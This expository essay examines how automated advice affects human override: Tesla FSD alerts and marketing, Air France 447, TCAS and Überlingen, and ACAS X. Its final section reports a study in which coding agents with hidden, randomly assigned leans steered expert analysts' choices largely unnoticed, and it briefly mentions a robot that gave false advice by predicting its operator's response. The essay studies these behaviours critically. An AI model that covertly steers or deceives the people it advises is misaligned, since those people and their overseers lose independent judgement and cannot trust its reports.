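According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A driver watching the road can hear a chime but may not see a yellow message on a screen. NHTSA asked Tesla why it made these changes and whether it had tested their effect on drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene.

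The quieter message may have been a reasonable attempt to save the stronger alert for real emergencies. If the old alert often went off when the cameras could see well, drivers might have learned to ignore it. NHTSA also asked about updates that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking, and whether those updates caused the system to miss more real problems. Making an alert less sensitive spares drivers interruptions, but it also gives them fewer warnings when they need one.

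In the same letter, NHTSA requested the records underlying an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. It could help show whether Tesla knew that drivers were getting too little warning.

### A drowsiness warning that recommends FSD

In September 2025, an observer of Tesla's software found new messages in version 2025.32.3. According to CleanTechnica (2025), they appeared when the driver was steering manually and the car detected signs of trouble. One read "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." Another read "Lane drift detected. Let FSD assist so you can stay focused."

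Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Tesla that year with concerns that such a function promoted FSD to drivers who might be unable to supervise it, although Tesla's manuals require an attentive driver. The European manual's advice to take a break reduces the danger by getting the driver off the road. The newer message keeps tired drivers on the road and has them monitor a system that rarely requires intervention, which tired people do badly.

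Suppose a woman is driving home at midnight and her car drifts twice. If she was going to keep driving whatever the screen said, FSD might well make her safer, since it will hold the lane better than she can. But the message may also persuade her to keep driving when she would otherwise have stopped. FSD would then prevent some of the errors caused by her drowsiness, while she would be less likely to catch FSD's errors. Which effect is larger depends on how many drivers would have stopped, and the message gives no way to find that out.

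In September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic representative from Illinois, asked the US transportation secretary about the message and pointed to an NBC News investigation that had found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas. Electrek reported that 17 of the videos dated from 2026. The videos show that some drivers fall asleep, or pretend to, with the system on, but not that the message encouraged any of them to do so.

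### What Tesla tells drivers outside the car

Drivers also form expectations from advertising and from statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA listed 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asked whether each matched the system's real abilities. When a user asked on X whether it was possible to text while using FSD, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Tesla posted that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk also shared a video of a driver making espresso and leaning back out of reach of the wheel while FSD was on.

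Tesla has responded to regulators and courts that it has repeatedly told drivers that the system can't drive by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. But many drivers said their cars gave no warning before behaving erratically, according to a news report carried by FIPA, a Canadian privacy association. Tesla's website does state that drivers must supervise the system. In one example from the NHTSA letter, "Drives for You" appeared at full size, while the requirement to supervise was in a smaller footnote at the bottom of the page.

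Tesla's safety statistics may also influence drivers. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Markey's office argued that the statistics may leave out some of the worst crashes, because a car whose communications are destroyed sends Tesla no data. Such an omission would matter for the driver's veto even if FSD were safer than an average driver, because someone who believes the system almost never fails has less reason to watch for a failure.

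California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) brought a case against Tesla in 2023 over the names and advertising of its driver-assistance features. It objected to claims including one that the car could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In December 2025, the DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing had broken state law. Electrek reported that the judge called the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual".

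The DMV reduced the judge's proposed 30-day suspensions of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars, and gave the company 60 days to stop using the term "Autopilot". Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to FSD's name. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced in February that Tesla had complied and would keep its licences.

Tesla then sued in Los Angeles to have the order cancelled, arguing that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). The new names apply in the meantime, but a driver who bought her car in 2021 may still have the old impression of what it can do.

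### The Benavides verdict

A jury in Miami considered the same division of responsibility in August 2025. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 100 km/h and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo.

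The jurors found Tesla 33% responsible. The company has to pay about $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the trial evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Tesla argued that the verdict "defies common sense" and that carmakers shouldn't have to pay for reckless drivers' conduct. Its supporters point out that the jury put most of the blame on McGee. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in its appeal brief that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would effectively require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard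 in the industry.

McGee knew he wasn't looking at the road, so no display deceived him about that. The dispute is over whether Tesla should have expected drivers to look away and designed the car accordingly. The jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla, rejecting the idea that a crash is entirely the driver's fault whenever the driver could have braked. The verdict was not final as of summer 2026 because the appeal was still pending.

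### Where the federal investigations stand

By autumn 2026, NHTSA was collecting evidence in its investigation of FSD in poor visibility. It gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of its questions, including a request for a full list of driver alerts, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The deadline for its question about the yellow message remained 12 August. NHTSA usually finishes an engineering analysis within 18 months, so a decision might not come before September 2027.

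Another investigation concerns traffic violations with FSD on, such as driving through red lights or into oncoming lanes. NHTSA opened it in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million vehicles (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). The number of incidents grew from 58 to 80 within two months, Electrek (2026) reported, and Tesla obtained several extensions, the last to 13 April 2026. NHTSA has also been examining how Tesla reports crashes.

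*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further deaths recorded in federal filings by November 2026. The agency had redacted parts of the records, so outsiders cannot easily tell what the car displayed or whether the driver had time to respond. The system did not necessarily cause a crash just because it was on.

### Manipulation, misleading marketing or poor design

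Autopilot's attention checks and steering override look like poor design. They made drivers worse at supervising the car, but nobody has shown that Tesla wanted inattentive drivers, and crashes hurt the company. NHTSA treated the problem as a safety defect and did not accuse Tesla of deceiving anyone about it.

The names and advertisements are better described as misleading marketing than as manipulation, because Tesla's commercial aim is obvious and a driver can check the claims against her manual. California found the marketing misleading, a finding Tesla has challenged in court. It still encourages drivers to trust the car more than they should, which impairs their judgement of when to watch the road.

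The drowsiness message comes closest to manipulation. It appears as a safety warning, recommends a product that Tesla sells by subscription, and reaches the driver when the car has evidence that her judgement is impaired. Unlike the doctors who saw Practice Fusion's pain alert, though, the driver can see that Tesla is recommending its own product. Tesla may sincerely be trying to prevent crashes, so calling the message manipulation would go too far unless internal records show otherwise.

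### A lane change that the driver may reject

So far the driver has had to notice the car's mistakes unprompted, but a car can also tell her what it is about to do and let her refuse. UN Regulation No. 171, which took effect on 22 September 2024, governs the approval of what it calls driver control assistance systems in countries that apply the UN's vehicle rules, including most of Europe. CLEPA, the European association of car-part suppliers, explains that the driver stays fully responsible for watching the road and the system. The rules no longer limit automated lane changes to motorways, according to ERTICO, a European partnership on transport technology.

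Regulators have since been working on rules for manoeuvres that the car initiates, in which the driver can reject a lane change she doesn't want. Early in 2026, a UN working party adopted another draft set of amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, Norway's representative welcomed stronger driver monitoring during the discussions but warned that more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres initiated by the car could bring assistance too close to full automation. Proposals from April 2026 would revise the provisions on detecting an inattentive driver and on starting a manoeuvre.

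A time budget makes Norway's concern easier to judge. Suppose a car is travelling at 110 km/h when its screen shows that it is about to move left. An attentive driver might need one second to notice the message, one to read it, two to check her mirror and blind spot, and one to decide and press a cancel button. In those five seconds, the car travels 153 metres. If she was looking at her phone or a passenger, she might need another two seconds to work out what is happening around her. These times are assumptions, and real drivers vary a great deal.

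She has slightly longer than the notice period, because the car doesn't enter the next lane at once. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.9 metres wide starts with 0.8 metres between its side and the line. If it makes a smooth lane change over five seconds, its side reaches the line after about 1.8 seconds. Her refusal is therefore in time if

time to refuse ≤ notice + 1.8 seconds.

| Notice | Distance covered during the notice | Attentive driver (5 s) | Distracted driver (7 s) |
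|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 92 m | 0.2 s too late | 2.2 s too late |
| 5 s | 153 m | 1.8 s to spare | 0.2 s too late |
| 7 s | 214 m | 3.8 s to spare | 1.8 s to spare |

The car also needs a moment to respond to the button, so the real margins would be smaller.

The driver's independent check is the two seconds she spends looking at the mirror and blind spot. With three seconds' notice, she can't finish this check and still refuse the lane change in time. She can refuse in time if she skips the check, but then she has only instinct and the car's message to rely on. Most proposed lane changes will be safe, so a driver with too little time to check will probably learn to let them all happen.

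She could, for example, miss a fast car approaching from behind. If it is doing 150 km/h in the left lane and is 80 metres back when the message appears, it gains about 11 metres on her every second. With three seconds' notice, it is only 27 metres behind when her car reaches the line. It may have looked safely far away in the mirror at the start, so she has to judge its speed as well as its distance, which takes longer than a glance.

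The wording of the message could use up this time or save it. "Moving left to pass" gives her a reason to agree, while "Moving left, car approaching from behind" helps her know where to look. Both could be true, but a manufacturer that wanted fewer cancelled lane changes would have a reason to prefer the first. A longer notice would help her only if she used it. In more than half of the Autopilot crashes that investigators could time, the driver had at least five seconds to react.

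Crash records can't separate the effect of a message from the driver's habits, the road and the weather. An experiment could isolate it by giving drivers in a simulator the same hazard with messages that differ in wording, colour or confidence, and recording who took over and how fast. The merging-car study described earlier influenced drivers through a car's movements rather than its messages, and those drivers were in a different vehicle. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any tests of the quieter alert and for its research on how quickly drivers react when they have to intervene. If Tesla has that research, it would be the most direct evidence of how these messages affect the driver's ability to override the car.

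## Cockpit advice: Air France 447 and collision-avoidance orders

An airliner's recorders let investigators reconstruct much of what the pilots saw, whereas a car's records rarely show what was on its screen before a crash. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings were wrong for about a minute at first, and the Airbus A330 could still fly normally, but a pilot raised the nose until the wings stalled, and the crew never recovered from the stall. Several signals in the cockpit favoured the wrong action, though nobody meant to mislead the pilots.

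### The flight director

The A330's flight director advises pilots on how to fly a chosen path by drawing two green bars on the screen in front of each pilot. The horizontal bar shows whether to raise or lower the nose, and the vertical bar shows whether to bank left or right. When the bars form a centred cross, the aircraft is on the path the computers have calculated. The autopilot carries out these commands, but a pilot flying by hand can ignore them.

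France's air accident investigator, the BEA, found in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that crews leave the flight director on for most of a flight. Air France's procedures told pilots either to follow the flight director's bars or to switch them off. Pilots therefore get long practice in following bars that are almost always right.

The flight director needs matching air data from at least two of three units. If the readings differ too much, the autopilot and the automatic control of engine power disconnect, and the flight director's bars disappear. A pilot has to press a button to get the autopilot back, but the bars return by themselves once two units have agreed for about a second.

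The bars can also return with a different target. Before the failure on flight 447, they showed how to hold the cruising altitude. When they came back 21 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the pilot had mistakenly put the aircraft into a climb of about 6,000 feet per minute, and the bars now showed how to keep climbing at that rate.

### From a blocked probe to a stall

The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. When the autopilot disconnected, the copilot in the right-hand seat took over and raised the nose from about 2.5 degrees to 11 degrees within seconds. The table shows the sequence BEA reconstructed.

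| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Flight director bars | Aircraft and crew |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Disappear | The pilot is already raising the nose |
| 12–16 | Aim for the cruising altitude | The other copilot has just said that they have lost the speeds |
| 21–31 | Aim for a climb of 6,000 ft/min | The other copilot asks the pilot to descend |
| 37–38 | Aim for a climb of 1,400 ft/min | The nose is coming down |
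| 42–95 | Aim for a climb of 1,400 ft/min | The continuous stall warning starts at 46 seconds; the aircraft reaches 38,000 ft, then falls |
| 95–167 | Absent | The captain returns at about 97 seconds; the stall warning stops soon after |
| 167–173 | Aim for a climb of 1,400 ft/min | The aircraft is still falling |

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The stall warning, a synthetic voice repeating "stall" followed by a cricket sound, ran continuously for 54 seconds while the pilot kept raising the nose.

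The warning then stopped, although the stall had worsened and the angle of attack had passed 40 degrees. The software rejected the angle readings whenever all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to work properly. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, the measured speeds rose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose again, which stopped the warning.

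Other signals made the same mistake more likely. The fall in measured speed could make an altimeter read about 300 feet too low. The screen for system messages showed a maximum speed but no minimum, and around the start of the stall warning an arrow on the speed scale probably indicated that the aircraft was accelerating. BEA thinks the pilot may have feared he was flying too fast, which would have made raising the nose seem reasonable. The crew received no message that the speed readings had failed, although the flight computers had detected the problem. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, which may have made the stall warning harder to recognise.

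### How far the bars influenced the pilot

The flight recorder did not store the position of the bars, so BEA calculated it from other data. The recorder also did not store the speed shown on the right-hand screen, which made the calculations less precise at some moments. BEA established from them that the bars vanished and returned several times and that their target changed. It also established that the crew never switched the bars off.

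BEA considers it likely that the pilot tried to follow the bars, because after the stall warning began he kept the aircraft symbol close to the horizontal bar, on average slightly above it. He may have believed that the bars were still guiding him to hold the cruising altitude. The bars could also have led him to a pitch of about 12.5 degrees, a figure he might have remembered from the stall procedure for take-off. But neither copilot called out the changes of target, and BEA acknowledges in its recommendations that it is "not sure" the crew followed the bars.

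The bars cannot fully explain the pilot's actions, because he began pulling up before they could have shown him a climb. When their target first became a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, they initially indicated that he should lower the nose, presumably because he was climbing even faster. Their influence would have mattered most from 42 to 95 seconds, when they commanded a climb while the aircraft was entering a stall.

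The Independent's *Final verdict on Air France 447* attributed the pilot's continued pulling up to a broken flight director. This goes further than the investigators at the BEA, who criticised the flight director's logic, not a breakdown. They listed its indications among several possible reasons the crew disregarded the stall warning.

The pilots could have checked the bars against the displays of pitch and engine power, which still worked. Neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which relied on those displays. It required crews to switch off the autopilot, the flight director and the automatic engine control, and to set a known pitch and power.

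The other copilot made a partial check. He compared the instruments, saw that the aircraft was climbing and asked the pilot several times to descend. The pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb, and the other copilot went back to the error messages. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft left the range in which it could fly safely.

An unusually poor crew does not explain all this. The BEA studied earlier cases in which airliners had lost their speed readings at cruising height. It found no sign that crews had performed the emergency manoeuvre, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Most of these crews probably escaped harm because they raised the nose less than Air France 447's crew did.

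### What changed after the accident

Among its 41 safety recommendations, BEA asked the European aviation regulator, EASA, to review the automatic return of the bars and consider requiring a pilot to switch them back on. It also wanted the bars to disappear or give appropriate guidance during a stall warning. Other recommendations included a visual stall warning, a review of how the stall warning worked at very low measured speeds, and a clear message when the computers detected a speed failure. BEA also asked for flight recorders to store the position of the bars, so that future investigators would not have to calculate it.

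Air France replaced its speed probes and gave crews extra simulator training in unreliable airspeed and high-altitude stalls. Regulators focused their changes on the autopilot. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0124R3* (2017) explains that two speed sources can agree while both are wrong. The flight director bars then return, and the crew can re-engage the autopilot, which may pitch the aircraft abruptly.

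EASA first dealt with this in 2010 by adding instructions to the flight manual. It later required software that prevents the autopilot from engaging when airspeed is unreliable. American regulators took the same two steps, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. EASA's directive describes no change to the automatic return of the bars.

Regulators had a good reason to start with the autopilot, because its errors move the aircraft without anyone's consent. But flight 447 stalled while a pilot was flying by hand, with the flight director's advice back on his screen. The test for restoring that advice was also weak. It relied on two matching speeds, but ice can block several probes at once, so both speeds can be wrong.

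### A false engine fire

Everyone aboard flight 447 died, so no one could ask the pilots whether they had noticed the bars. A simulator experiment suggests that their memories might not have settled the question. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reported on 25 airline pilots who flew simulated flights in a cockpit with computer displays. During one flight, an automated message warned of an engine fire, but the other fire signals were absent and the engine instruments gave normal readings.

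The pilots had said beforehand that a fire message alone would not establish that an engine was on fire. Yet all those who received the message shut down the engine. When the researchers asked them about the decision afterwards, about two-thirds remembered at least one other sign of fire that the simulator had not shown.

Mosier and colleagues call this form of automation bias a commission error. They also tested for omission errors, in which pilots miss problems because the automation does not report them. Making some pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of their assigned group, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, so it may reflect other differences between the pilots.

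The experiment was small, and the shutdowns were defensible. A twin-engined airliner can fly on one engine, but an engine fire can destroy it, so a pilot may sensibly act before she is certain. The false memories are harder to excuse. If an operator sincerely remembers a check that never happened, her account may lead an investigator to conclude that the safeguard worked.

Inexperienced people made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a study by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick in which 80 students used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. When the aid failed, those with the aid did much worse than the students who had only the instruments, which suggests that the aid made them less likely to use the instruments.

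Such checks are demanding in modern cockpits because pilots often cannot see the thing they are judging and have to work out whether several displays are consistent. Mosier argues in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* that this calls for analysis more than intuition. The pilots in the false-fire experiment had plenty of inconsistent displays, but they seem to have remembered a consistent set.

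### Orders that pilots are supposed to obey

Collision-avoidance rules require pilots to obey automated orders at once, even if a human controller disagrees. This is the opposite of the obvious lesson from these cases, which is to give pilots more reason and more time to question automated advice.

The Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. It uses the replies to calculate how far away each aircraft is and how soon it will be at its closest. TCAS announces "traffic" if another aircraft may become a threat. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, an order such as "climb" or "descend", usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

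Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude, and one is ordered to climb and the other to descend, each at 25 feet per second. Leaving out the time they need to begin the maneuver, they will be 1,000 feet apart vertically after 20 seconds if both crews obey. If one crew stays level instead, they will be 500 feet apart. If one crew does the opposite of its order, both aircraft move in the same direction and the vertical distance between them stays at zero.

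A pilot who refuses a collision-avoidance order has no safe default, unlike a pipeline operator, who can refuse a proposal and leave the valve shut, which is usually safe. Even a sensible manoeuvre can be fatal if it cancels out what the other aircraft is doing.

### The Überlingen collision

This happened over Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002. A Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo jet were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet. The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. TCAS issued a climb order to the Tupolev's crew and a descent order to the Boeing's.

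The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, they received the order 14 seconds after the first traffic alert and switched off the autopilot about two seconds later to fly the manoeuvre. A pilot on the Tupolev pointed out the TCAS order to "climb", but the crew followed the controller's instructions. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the orders, killing all 71 people on board, 69 of them on the Tupolev, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

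The order of events probably mattered. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) puts the TCAS order first, but the German investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) puts the controller's instruction seven seconds before it. On that timing, the crew had already begun to descend when TCAS ordered a climb, so obeying TCAS meant reversing a decision they had just made on a human's instruction.

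The controller was an independent source of advice, but he had worse information than TCAS. His radar picture updated less often and did not show TCAS's orders, so he could not know that the Boeing had also been told to descend. His advice undid TCAS's plan, although a second opinion usually helps an operator. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes BFU's conclusion that the collision would not have happened if both crews had obeyed TCAS.

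The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule to follow. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, writes that American rules already put TCAS ahead of the controller, while those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) did not address conflicts between the two. The TCAS guide for pilots called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could take to mean that the controller came first. BFU also criticised the international rules as ambiguous, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

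In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people had nearly collided after a trainee controller contradicted a TCAS order. Eleven people were seriously injured. Japan published its report eleven days after the Überlingen collision and asked ICAO to decide which instruction should take precedence. According to MiGFlug, ICAO gave TCAS orders precedence over controllers' instructions in November 2003.

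Controllers therefore can no longer veto a TCAS order. Pilots still can, but only when obeying would endanger the aircraft. For example, a stall warning takes priority over TCAS. BFU describes the system as a "last line of defence" and says crews have only one procedure, which is to follow the order (FlightGlobal).

### How often pilots comply

Pilots have not always obeyed the rule. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) reported radar measurements from the Boston area in which only 13% of pilots responded as quickly and strongly as the TCAS designers had assumed. Another 63% moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24% moved the wrong way.

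Not all of these responses were mistakes. Some pilots probably saw the other aircraft and judged there was no danger, and TCAS issues many orders to aircraft that would have missed each other anyway. But the risk is greater when both aircraft depend on coordinated orders. If each pilot had an independent 24% chance of moving the wrong way, both would go the right way in about 58% of encounters, and exactly one would go the wrong way in about 36%.

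Engineers have used evidence about pilots' responses to improve the advice. One TCAS order, "adjust vertical speed, adjust", meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots did the opposite. A later version of TCAS replaced it with "level off, level off", which is much harder to misunderstand. That version also became better at detecting when one crew was not complying, so that it could reverse the other crew's order in time.

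Airbus went further by letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. According to Airframer, a pilot flying by hand is now guided through it by the flight director's bars. Previously she had to switch the bars off first, because they might have contradicted TCAS. With the autopilot on, she can only override the manoeuvre if she objects. This should raise compliance, but it also means the aircraft can follow a mistaken order without any action from her.

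### Planning around a slow pilot

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote and adjusted by hand. Its successor, ACAS X, takes its advice from a table that a computer calculated in advance. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains the method, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed for the American aviation regulator.

The designers describe each encounter by a few quantities, including the difference in altitude, how fast each aircraft is climbing or descending, the time left until they are closest, and the advice already in force. They assign a very large penalty to the aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, and a small penalty to issuing, strengthening or reversing an order. Without the small penalties, the safest policy would be to issue orders constantly.

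Dynamic programming finds the best advice by working backwards from the moment of closest approach. With no time left, the cost of a situation depends only on whether the aircraft are dangerously close. With n seconds left, the lowest expected cost of situation s is

Jₙ(s) = minₐ [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Jₙ₋₁(s′)].

Here a is a possible piece of advice, including silence, and c is its immediate cost. P is the chance that the encounter will be in situation s′ one second later. The computer calculates the costs with one second left, uses them to calculate the costs with two seconds left, and continues back to the start of the encounter. In flight, ACAS X estimates how likely it is to be in each situation, weights the costs by those likelihoods, and chooses the advice with the lowest weighted cost.

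P has to account for the pilot, because the aircraft's next position depends on whether she has begun to respond. Suppose her aircraft is level with another that will hold its altitude, and she needs 100 feet of vertical separation. If she accelerates upward at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity until she is climbing at 25 feet per second, then holds that rate, she needs about 5.6 seconds once she starts.

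A planner that assumes she always starts exactly five seconds after the order could wait until 11 seconds before the closest approach to issue it. Real pilots' delays vary. If she has a one-in-six chance of starting in each second, her delay still averages five seconds but is sometimes much longer. The table shows how often she would fail to reach 100 feet in time.

| Order given before closest approach | Delay always 5 s | Delay varies, average 5 s |
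|---|---|---|
| 11 s | 0% | 33% |
| 20 s | 0% | 6% |
| 30 s | 0% | 1% |

Earlier orders reduce the risk from pilots who respond slowly but disturb more flights that were never in danger, and too many unnecessary orders could make pilots less willing to comply. The small penalties for issuing orders are meant to balance these effects. In simulations, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that the calculated table could reduce both collision risk and the number of alerts compared with TCAS.

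### Why predicting the pilot is acceptable here

ACAS X predicts how a person will respond and chooses its advice accordingly, much like the scouting robot that planned around its operator's trust. The robot gave false advice because it predicted that she would do the opposite. ACAS X allows for pilots who may be slow by issuing the right order earlier or more strongly. Even with the response rates in the Boston figures, there would be no reason to reverse an order, since 76% of pilots moved in the right direction.

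A pilot can also accept the system's aim of avoiding a collision without needless manoeuvres, because she and everyone else on both aircraft want the same thing. The designers decide how to weigh collision risk against needless orders before anyone installs the system, and it does not adjust that balance in flight to make her more likely to approve. She might prefer a different balance, but the designers' choice is open to review in advance, unlike the sales target behind Practice Fusion's pain alert.

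Because the table is fixed, outsiders can test it before any pilot relies on it. Engineers can run the logic through millions of simulated encounters, including ones in which pilots respond late or not at all. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) uses mathematical proof to determine when an order is safe, and reports cases in which an early version of ACAS X gave advice that conflicted with those safety conditions. A hospital could not check a conversational assistant as thoroughly, because nobody can list everything it might say.

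Collision-avoidance systems coordinate their orders between aircraft, which gives pilots a reason to obey that doesn't apply to most advice. An experienced doctor may know more about her patient than the software does, but a pilot cannot know what order the other crew has received. Even a pilot with excellent judgement can therefore go in the same direction as the other aircraft.

Refusals of collision-avoidance orders also leave better evidence than refusals in most settings. Radar and flight recorders can show the order, what each aircraft did and how close they came. If a pilot disobeyed, analysts can simulate what would have happened if she had complied, which is harder to do for a treatment that a doctor rejected. The records also let engineers identify orders that pilots misunderstand, as they did with "adjust vertical speed".

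These conditions make hidden aims unlikely, but they offer less protection against false data. The flight director on flight 447 also had a fixed purpose that the pilots shared, and regulators had approved it before it entered service. It still displayed commands to climb during a stall. TCAS also depends on the signals it receives, and in January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that an attacker with radio equipment could make it detect aircraft that did not exist. An attacker who managed this outside a laboratory would benefit from the rule that pilots must obey TCAS orders at once.

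## Experts working with AI agents that lean one way

Radar records can show whether a pilot should have obeyed a collision-avoidance order, but much expert work has no such test. A statistician may have two sound ways to analyse the same data that lead to opposite recommendations. If an AI agent talks her into one, nobody could find a mistake in her choice. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) measured how often this happens when an agent has a preference the expert doesn't know about.

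### Leans set by coin flip

Researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme recruited 50 people experienced in causal inference, a set of methods for estimating what effect something had. Each participant analysed data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The task concerned a fictional farming co-operative that had to either expand or discontinue a paid advisory programme. Participants made four decisions about the analysis and then recommended a policy.

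Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that one of the four decisions was whether to give every farm equal weight or to give larger farms more. This choice can reverse the recommendation, as an invented example shows. Suppose 80 farms have 50 hectares each and lose $10 a hectare on the programme after paying for it, while 20 farms have 500 hectares each and gain $10 a hectare. Counting every farm equally gives an average loss of $6 a hectare, which favours ending the programme, while counting every hectare equally gives an average gain of about $4, which favours expanding it. An analyst could defend the first method because the members of a co-operative are equals, and the second because it reflects what happens on most of the land.

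The four decisions and the final recommendation each had two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. Participants did not know their agents leaned this way, but they had the data and skill to try the analysis both ways.

A coin flip determined each lean, so the leans carried no information about which option was better. Participants who ignored the agent would have matched its lean about half the time.

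### What the analysts chose

On the four analytical decisions, participants went with the agent's lean 86% of the time. Some of those matches would have happened anyway, so the researchers also compared how often participants chose an option when the agent favoured it and when the agent favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points. If nobody chose an option merely because the agent opposed it, the coin flip determined about 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, participants would have made the same choice whichever way the agent leaned, and half of those choices happened to match the lean.

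Participants who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other one. The agent's lean raised the switching rate by 53 percentage points. Settling on an answer before asking the AI gave these analysts limited protection, though it may have helped some of the physicians in the neurocritical care experiment. But a good argument is a fair reason to switch when both sides are defensible.

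The direct evidence on the final recommendation is weaker. The estimated effect of the agent's lean was 17 points on the recommendation itself (p = 0.07) and 23 points on whether participants recommended a policy that conflicted with their own estimate (p = 0.11). Either effect could have been chance.

Yet in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The leans probably affected the recommendations through the analysts' earlier choices. An analyst whose choices produce a loss will tend to recommend ending the programme, whatever the agent argues at the end. The 82% is less reliable than the 86% because a statistical model can pick up chance patterns when there are only 50 recommendations.

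Afterwards, participants could usually say correctly what they had chosen, and over half felt the recommendation was more their own work than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Wright reports that six people guessed the study was about AI's influence on decisions, but none suspected the coin flips.

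The pilots who shut down an engine over a false fire message remembered warning signs that had never appeared. These analysts correctly remembered what they had chosen, but most didn't mention where their reasons came from. This omission may be less serious than it sounds, since people asked to justify a decision usually give reasons rather than sources, and someone convinced by an argument will naturally repeat it. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. Either way, a supervisor reading the justifications would see competent reasoning and, most of the time, no sign that an agent had supplied it.

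### Why nobody can score this as error

Studies of overreliance usually count how often people accept wrong advice or reject right advice. Those counts, like the catch rate, require a correct answer. When both options are defensible, the agent's advice isn't wrong either way, so these measures show no errors even if an analyst follows the agent's lean every time.

An independent check is also less useful than usual here. The pipeline operator could phone someone at the valve to find out whether there was a leak, but an analyst can't determine from the farm data whether to weight each farm or each hectare equally. If she runs the analysis both ways, she learns that the recommendation depends on that choice, which is worth telling the board, but someone still has to make it.

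Any damage would appear across many analyses. Suppose 100 research teams would split evenly between two methods. If they all used agents with the same lean and responded as these participants did, about 86 would choose the same method. Readers of their papers would see strong agreement among experts, most of it produced by one model. In a report on its survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, Anthropic similarly warns that AI's analytical choices could influence what people believe about the economy and society.

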